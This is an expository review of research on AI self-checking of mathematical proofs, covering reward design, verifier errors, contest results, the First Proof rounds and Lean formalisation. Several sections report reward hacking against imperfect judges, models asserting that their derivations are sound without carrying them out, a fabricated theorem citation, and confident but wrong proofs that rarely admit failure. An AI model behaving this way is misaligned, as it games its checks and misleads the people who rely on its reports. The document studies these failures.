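For its next model, M3, MiniMax made few false acceptances a higher priority than average accuracy. A false rejection usually costs one proof among many, while a false acceptance becomes an example for the model to copy. The new scoring system has four stages:

- Simple rules give zero to defective outputs, such as empty, repetitive or excessively long ones.
- A separate model rewrites the proof in a standard format, without stock openings, step headings or "Verification" sections.
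- Three judges grade the rewritten proof. Two use a marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without one.
- The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The standard format makes it harder to earn marks for style, and the judge without a marking scheme is harder to satisfy with keywords. Taking the lowest score applies pessimistic verification to training. The rewriting is also risky, because a model that tidies a proof may fill a gap in it, and M3 would then be rewarded for an argument it did not write.

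MiniMax also skips problems where all the proofs in a group get nearly the same score. Its training rule, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, magnifies small differences within such a group. If 15 of 16 proofs score 0.50 and the other scores 0.52, the rule gives that one about +3.9, the same as it would give a single right answer among 15 wrong ones. If MiniMax kept these problems, a chance difference of 0.02 would affect training as strongly as a real solution.

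The outside judges' verdicts and comments also served to train M3 as a checker. Its reward was

R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict,

where R_error measures how well the errors it reports match those the judges reported, and R_verdict whether it reached their verdict. Guessing the verdict therefore earns less than a third of the reward. But the labels came from models, so M3 could also learn to overlook whatever they overlooked. MiniMax trained a third version to repair faulty proofs and then merged the three skills into one model.

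### M3 as its own checker

MaxProof is the search that M3 uses on contest problems. It is a form of self-checking because the same model does every step. M3 writes 32 proofs, checks each one four times, and chooses four good but varied ones. It revises each in two ways, once by patching the reported faults and once by trying a different route. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if at least two proofs pass all their checks. It requires two because a single passing proof could be a false acceptance. M3 then compares the finalists in pairs to pick the proof to submit.

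MiniMax's checking prompt instructs M3 to separate what the proof states from what M3 worked out while reading it. Without this instruction, MiniMax found, the checker would fill in the missing steps of an unfinished proof and then approve it. Naik and colleagues saw gpt-oss-120B do the same. MiniMax counts the instruction among the changes that helped most.

The table shows M3's scores out of 42, which Sawant reports with and without the search.

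| Contest | Single attempt | With MaxProof |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 |

Both scores with MaxProof are above the threshold for a human gold medal. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, extra attempts alone cannot explain the gain, so M3's judgement must have helped, either in choosing proofs or in guiding revisions. These results are evidence that checking removes bad steps only if the contest grades are independent of the judges that shaped M3.

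By the fourth round, M3 had written a proof worth full marks for nine of the 12 problems. Sawant attributes one of the three remaining cases to a missing idea. In the other two, M3 had written a proof worth 6 out of 7 but submitted a worse one. Sawant also observes that the proofs with full marks tend to rely on exhaustive case analysis rather than elegance. The strict judges may also have changed M3's style, but in a way that adds mathematical content.

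### Gains that outside graders confirmed

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Nvidia officially entered in the 2026 IMO. Three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model write proofs, and two of them also check proofs during the search. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 checks give it full marks. If no proof passes, the models revise the best ones using the checkers' comments, for up to eight rounds.

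The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own checks had put the total at about 32, as did a separate jury of models that graded proofs after the contest. Both scored Problems 3 and 6 too high, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a blind spot that the models share. A jury of models can therefore confirm a checker's mistakes even if it took no part in the search.

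But the mistake was small. If all 16 checks had passed a proof of Problem 3 or Problem 6, that problem would have counted for seven points and the internal total would have been at least 35. The total was lower, so the checks accepted proofs of the four solved problems but not of these two. Six problems are too few to estimate an error rate, but this result is the opposite of what happened with M2.

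Nvidia let the search continue after the deadline. After more than eight hours, it produced a new proof for Problem 6 that scored higher on the system's own checks than the submitted proof but still did not pass. Independent mathematicians, who had not seen the official marking scheme, gave the new proof 4 points out of 7. The official graders had given the submitted proof 1 point. In this case, the proof that scored higher on the system's checks was also the better proof.

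Training one of the three versions by reinforcement learning raised its training reward and the score GPT-5.5 gave it on a separate set of 133 problems. Moshkov and colleagues mostly followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design, but removed the part that rewarded accurate self-assessment. So the improvement is evidence that training against a checker can work, but it doesn't show whether rewarding a model for judging itself helps.

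*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the same contest when run with their developers' own coding agents and with a system called AutoFyn. A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A different frontier model audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 with its developer's agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points.

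The loop that wrote the proofs never received the grades, so AutoFyn could not have tuned the proofs to these graders. However, the comparison covers AutoFyn as a whole and does not isolate the effect of checking. Software also did not make up for every weakness in the models. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with either kind of software, but no other model solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs.

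### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out mathematically when an imperfect checker makes a model worse. Let A be the share of answers that the checker accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, so the share of correct answers is A(1 − h). Training that follows the reward exactly never lowers A. Correctness nevertheless falls whenever

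A × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of A).

The left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers.

A second formula gives the condition for h to grow. Divide the model's answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the change to the model's parameters that most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's probability. Then h grows exactly when

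(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term with h is never negative, and it increases with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A model learns from its own answers, so accepted errors tend to produce more accepted errors. The other term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Length could have had this effect in M2. If good proofs are longer than rejected ones, and padded proofs are longer still, then learning to write longer proofs favours padded proofs most.

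In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, both acceptance and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked at only part of each answer. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the checker would accept, and answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The task has little in common with proofs, and the researchers made the checker weak on purpose, so the result doesn't show how large the gap between acceptance and correctness usually is.

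The checker's verdicts alone cannot reveal this problem. Training uses the answers and the verdicts, but not the answers' actual correctness, so its records would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or many were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish these cases from the records alone. MiniMax could detect the problem in M2 because it had other sources of information, including a second scorer and people who noticed that a derivation was missing.

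In the digit task, a limited amount of outside information was enough. The researchers revealed which of a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct and added a correction that steered training away from the errors found. The model then got 95.2% of answers right, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. For proofs, a partial audit would mean having experts read some of the proofs the checker accepts.

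Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the training method instead. They trained a small Qwen model on school word problems with a larger Qwen model as judge. Although the judge could see the right answers, the small model learned to exploit it, and its true score collapsed. The researchers prevented this by making training maximise

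(average reward) − γ‖gradient of the average reward‖².

The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes when the model changes slightly, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The idea is that two nearly identical answers should be about equally good, so a sudden jump in the score is probably the judge's mistake.

This assumption suits proofs less well, because changing a single sign can make a valid proof invalid. The penalty also targets narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues do not show that it helps where a judge is wrong over a wide range of similar answers, as a checker would be if it missed the same gap in every wording.

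### Claims and checks that prove nothing

Models can also learn to claim that their work is good without improving it. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored answers to science and health questions against a list of criteria. One model had first learned to imitate answers that a stronger model wrote while seeing the criteria. Late in training on science questions, 75.2% of its responses contained phrases that mentioned the criteria or vouched for the response. One response got full marks for a physics derivation that it described but did not carry out. Another model's response to the same question gave formulas and scored 0.648.

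When the same judge regraded the flagged responses and was told not to reward mere claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model, trained with the same reward, had been prepared differently. It wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities that the stronger model gave to each next token. Only 1.7% of its responses contained such phrases, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so the preparation made a large difference. The judge recognised empty claims only when told to look for them. In a proof, a "Verification" section that declares every step sound could earn marks in the same way.

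Even a real check can prove very little. Ren and colleagues found that in physics and chemistry, models often recall a formula or compound and then use the data in the problem only to confirm it. The data may fit other candidates just as well, so the check does not replace the derivation. Guessed formulas made up 66% of the shortcuts in physics, and guessed answers made up 60% of those in chemistry. One model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution" before it proposed and checked an answer.

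These shortcuts can change which model looks best. GPT-5.5 gave more right answers than Kimi-K3 (48.1% to 46.9%), but when Ren and colleagues gave no credit for answers with a shortcut, Kimi-K3 led (41.7% to 38.0%).

### Does a trained checker look past style?

If a checker judged only the mathematics, polishing a proof would not help it pass. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to such a checker by training on varied proofs. Their 20,904 examples include contest solutions, proofs by several models, rewritten proofs, and official proofs whose missing steps were filled in by a model. For most of the model-written proofs, the researchers used a label only if five judgements from three models agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, and the researchers discarded 12 of those batches.

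After training, the smallest checker's accuracy on 238 proofs labelled by people rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, and the largest one's rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. The paper's breakdown by type of error implies that the smallest checker still accepted about 43% of invalid proofs, down from 56%. It accepted about 90% of valid proofs before and after training, so it got better at finding faults without becoming stricter towards good proofs.

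To test whether style mattered, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite test proofs in three other styles while keeping their logical structure. The table shows the smallest checker's accuracy in per cent.

| Style of proof | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6 | 76.8 |
| Mathematics forum | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Textbook | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| Research article | 65.0 | 67.5 |

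The paper calls the trained checker robust because it beats the untrained one in every style. But the gain is smaller in the new styles, and the trained checker's accuracy is 8 to 19 points lower there than on the original proofs. About 59% of the original proofs are valid. If the forum versions have the same mix, a program that accepted all of them would be slightly more accurate than the trained checker. Part of the drop may not be due to style, since forum proofs leave more to the reader and the rewriting may have added or repaired faults.

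Variety in the training data seems to have helped. When the researchers left out the different ways of prompting models for proofs, accuracy was 69.9%, lower than before training. That version also had only about a third of the data, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

The checkers' own reasoning can also become hollow, because their reward depended only on the final verdict. In one example from training, the checker repeated itself about the output format, cited unspecified "computational mistakes" and still reached the right verdict. The researchers added a second model to withhold the reward when the reasoning was garbled, but it did not check whether the stated reasons were correct.

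Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found a related weakness in their own trained checkers. Reinforcement learning improved the checkers' scores on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer, where an answer key shows which accepted solutions were wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that current models often reward style or procedure rather than mathematical validity.

### What favours removal, and what favours polishing

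M2 used a single judge, a fixed marking scheme and a long training run, all of which favour polishing. Several different judges, a standard format and regular human audits should help, because each either leaves the model fewer errors to exploit or adds information that the checker lacks. The model's earlier training also matters, as Wang, Shi and colleagues found with their two starting points.

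The difficulty of the problems may matter just as much. Moya and colleagues' simulation went wrong when many of the accepted answers were wrong from the start, which is likely on problems that a model can rarely solve. On IMO shortlist problems, for instance, nearly all the proofs that the imaginary checker accepted would be invalid, so training against it would mostly reward errors. Nvidia trained only on problems that its model had solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by another model, which presumably kept the share of accepted errors lower.

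It remains unclear what self-checking contributes beyond an outside checker. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same checker, but reward only one for judging its own proofs accurately. At several stages of training, both copies would write new proofs and judge them. Experts would grade a random sample of these proofs, presented in a standard format, without knowing which copy wrote each one or whether any checker had accepted it. The same experts could also grade proofs from before and after several rounds of revision, to measure the effect of self-checking without further training.

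Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Detecting a rise in the share of valid proofs from 30% to 40%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 350 proofs at each stage, so two copies at two stages would require about 1,400. Undergraduates spent about 90 hours in total labelling 864 contest proofs for Yang, Wang and colleagues, with at least two people reading each proof. At that rate, 1,400 proofs would take about 150 hours, though harder proofs would need more expert readers and more time.

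## Does self-checking hold up on unsolved research problems?

Graders can compare a model's proof of a contest problem with a reference solution. Open problems have no reference solution, and often only a few specialists can judge a proposed proof. The answer may also be unknown, so a model can spend days trying to prove something false. This doesn't happen with a contest problem that begins "prove that", because its conclusion is known to be true.

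Valid proofs of open problems are also rare. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt of up to 72 hours at each of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them. The other four models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

If 3% of a model's proofs of open problems are valid, the hypothetical checker from the first section would accept about 22 invalid proofs for every valid one. If it accepted 10% of invalid proofs instead of 60%, it would still accept nearly four for every valid one. It would have to accept only about 1% of invalid proofs for three in four of its accepted proofs to be valid.

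### Ten problems with unpublished proofs

First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, imitates open problems with questions whose answers its organisers can grade. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* in February 2026. They had proofs but kept them encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems.

The organisers first tried the best public models themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. One organiser, Martin Hairer, had also posted a sketch of a proof of the first problem on his website, but the models could not fill in its gaps.

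Letting public models check one another helped little. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that amateurs and professional mathematicians built networks of models that discussed each other's mistakes. All these efforts together solved one more problem.

The companies did better with their own systems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and at first believed that six of its proofs were likely to be correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it withdrew its confidence in one of them, for Problem 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, passed work between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. The company does not say which of these steps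 the proof of Problem 2 went through, but whatever checking it received missed the fault.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia appeared to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one proof. A count of correct proofs does not show how often a system declined to answer and how often it was wrong. This difference matters for self-checking because a reader can spend days refuting a wrong proof but loses no time on a refusal.

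Sun describes one of Aletheia's two solutions to Problem 7 as two proofs, the first with a well-hidden fatal error and the second dependent on the first. GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating precisely what was wrong, partly because counterexamples were hard to find online. Sun wanted to test whether his checking method could find the fatal error. Because other faults could have distracted the model, he cut the solution down to its first proof and added an assumption that specialists take for granted.

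Mathematicians who read the submissions found the errors unlike those students make. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett that models cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. Referees usually assume that an author who uses the vocabulary well understands the subject, so with these proofs they lose a useful clue about where to look for errors.

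### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The second round, in June 2026, had stricter rules. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) themselves ran four publicly available systems on ten new problems, allowing 24 hours and no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call models many times to write, criticise and revise proofs.

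Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Every solution had at least two referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only corrections so routine that the referee would not need to see them again. Poor writing and missing citations did not count as mathematical faults.

The table counts the editors' final verdicts.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
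|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering one problem. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

UCLA's harness used the same model as the single prompt and passed the same five problems, at about 40 times the cost. Its checks may still have improved individual arguments without changing the verdicts. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is itself several models working together, so it may already have done much of the checking internally. Lu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why strong reasoning models gain little from checking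 their work again.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that, on the nine problems its system completed, the system solved six and the single prompt solved four, at about $350 a problem instead of $12. The system's main model was GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model used for the single prompt, but it could also consult Claude and Gemini. The two extra solutions may therefore be due to the outside checkers or to the many additional attempts that the larger budget allowed.

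### What the failed proofs admitted

Of the 22 solutions that did not pass, the editors' summaries describe four as openly incomplete. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4, for instance, included a clear statement that the main result had not been established. Two others were ambiguous. One was labelled partial but then continued as if it were complete, and in the other the system seemed to notice that it had gone wrong. The summaries of the remaining 16 do not mention any admission of failure.

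ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had five failures and, according to these summaries, admitted none of them. OpenAI supplied its prompt, which told it not to return until it had a complete proof, so it had little room to decline. Four of the six clear or ambiguous admissions came from Momus, whose developers reported a technical fault in the run. One sign of the fault was that the software had inserted disclaimers into some outputs, so some of those admissions may not reflect the model's own judgement.

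The failed proofs often gave routine steps in great detail and the hardest step in too little. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 covered easy material at length, then justified the crucial step with standard arguments that were not sufficient. MiniMax's M2 had learned during training to write similar illogical shortcuts.

In other cases, the invalid step was a citation. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper does not contain that theorem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and the rest of the proof follows easily from it, so a checker that examines only the logic would find nothing wrong.

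ChatGPT made a subtler error on Problem 5, where it claimed a complete proof that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The argument needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited gives the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem. The editors observed that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

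A model can catch a false citation only if it opens the source and compares the wording. The harnesses tried to check citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still found many failures. Some correct proofs closely followed published work without crediting it, so the models were better at using the literature than at citing it accurately.

Reading these proofs took a lot of expert time. The referees met at Harvard for two days, which came to about 1.5 referee-days per solution. One referee wrote that an expert might need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), Hairer said that it takes considerable effort to convince oneself that an AI proof is right, because "it somehow doesn't write in an honest way."

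### A penalty for wrong proofs

The scoring in a third round, in October 2026, took into account the effort of reading a wrong proof. Five systems attempted ten problems, and referees marked each submission on a scale from −1 to 1. Declining a problem earned 0. If a wrong proof always scored −1 and a right one 1, submitting would raise a system's expected score only if its proof was more likely to be right than wrong.

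*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts a problem as passed when the average correctness score is at least 0.5, though a pass could still include small errors. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. ProofCouncil had previously passed six, but the problems and scoring had changed, so the increase is not a direct measure of progress.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems. Of the five proofs it submitted, three passed and two fell short. If its unsubmitted proofs were all wrong, withholding them raised its pass rate from 30% to 60%. But the referees never saw those proofs, so how many were correct is unknown. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, so it solved at least four of the five that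 Siege declined.

### Separating the prover from the checker

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking on unsolved problems. Mathematicians in probability, operator algebra, algebraic geometry, fluid equations and inverse problems contributed 18 research projects. QED, a system of cooperating AI agents, solved five of them without human guidance. The contributing experts confirmed that the proofs were correct and original, and compared three of the results to work published in specialist journals.

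An and colleagues warn that a model tends to accept its own arguments if it checks a proof in the session where it wrote it. Their earliest attempts already used separate calls for writing and checking, but the same model did both jobs and often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. They therefore designed a more demanding check. The checking agent sees only the problem and the finished proof, and has to do the following:

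- Compare the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word.
- Open each cited source, find the exact result and confirm that its conditions hold.
- Confirm that the intermediate claims together give the full result.
- Check every step of the argument, but only after the proof has passed the earlier checks.

QED also requires the writing agent to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full. The checker looks for words such as "clearly" in the marked passages and for difficult steps that the writer left unmarked. When the researchers removed this requirement on two of the probability problems, the writer proved the easier of two required bounds and only sketched the harder one. Marking the difficult steps makes an illogical shortcut harder to miss among routine details.

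If a proof fails, another agent decides whether to repair it, change part of the plan or make a new one. Without this arrangement, the writer kept abandoning its strategy when it reached a difficult step. All ten single attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro, five on each of the two probability problems, omitted essential steps.

The most useful evidence about checking comes from 214 proofs that GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked. It accepted 17, and experts later accepted all 17. This counts as self-checking, though the check used a fresh context and was much more structured than a request to look again. An and colleagues had blamed earlier false acceptances partly on using the same model to write and check proofs, so the structure probably mattered a good deal, but they did not compare the old and new checks on the same proofs.

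The reported false-positive rate of 0 out of 17 is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. Seventeen proofs are too few to estimate this share precisely. If one accepted proof in ten were invalid, a sample of 17 would still contain no invalid proofs about 17% of the time. Several of the accepted proofs may also have come from the same project.

The 197 rejected proofs are more informative about false acceptances, as defined in the first section. Since every accepted proof was valid, the checker must have rejected every invalid one in the sample. If nearly all 197 were invalid and independent, its false acceptance rate would probably be below about 1.5%, close to what open problems require. But many were probably revisions of the same argument, and some may have had obvious gaps, so the true limit could be higher. It is also unknown how many of the 197 were valid, so QED's checker may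 have rejected valid proofs to keep its accepted ones reliable.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 groups of related results. At the pace of First Proof's June referees, reading them all would take about 1,100 days of expert work, and longer if the manuscripts exceed First Proof's 12-page limit.

According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain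 errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

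Reports conflict about who found the problems. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae says experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. Neither report says whether a model took part. If a model found the wrong sign on a later reading, that would be a success for self-checking, although the checks before release had missed the error. On 29 November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three.

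The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (3 of 722) counts only errors that somebody had found, and few people had read the manuscripts closely, so it is not the error rate of self-checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 in his area, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

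The 722 manuscripts are also a selected sample. They leave out most of the roughly 4,000 problems, and Lean had already ruled out an invalid proof for many of the results they include. The errors are not independent, since one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts. To measure self-checking, OpenAI would have to report how many proofs the model had accepted before anyone used Lean or consulted a mathematician, and how many of those later turned out to be invalid. Its attempts to translate the proofs into Lean could provide some of this data if it separated mathematical gaps from difficulties with the translation.

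According to Infobae, Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Readers would then have started with results whose proofs they did not need to check line by line, leaving more time for the others.

### What Lean settles

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem is proved. Lean is an outside check even when the model wrote both the argument and the code and no person takes part. Its result does not depend on the model's judgment, on how confident the model sounds, or on a checker that shares the model's habits.

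Formalising and verifying a proof can take much less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve its version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalisation and verification took another 17 hours.

Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem matches the question a mathematician asked. The Putnam equation from the first section, 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, is an example. The problem asks for which positive integers n the equation has a solution in positive integers a, b and c, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. If the person or model writing the formal statement uses natural numbers and leaves out the requirement that a, b and c be positive, a = b = c = 0 is a solution for every positive n. Lean would then accept a short, valid proof that every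 positive n works, while the answer to the actual problem is n = 1 only.

Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original problem. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but it can require expert knowledge when the definitions are complicated. QED's first check makes the same comparison for proofs in prose. If a model does this comparison without help, even a system that uses Lean still relies partly on self-checking.

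A written paper can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. The paper may claim a stronger result, leave out an assumption or give an explanation with an invalid step that the Lean proof avoids. In the last case, the theorem is still proved, but the written explanation can mislead readers who rely on it. LeanPRM's mislabelled steps came from the same kind of mismatch between prose and code.

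A Lean proof does not show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. Lean would have accepted correct versions of those proofs even though other people had found them first.

Lean proofs can also be hard for people to learn from. Early in 2026, an AI system named Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 with a proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents that proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which its writer produced with ChatGPT and then checked by hand to roughly the standard of a journal submission. Lean had already verified the theorem, but it had not checked the new explanation.
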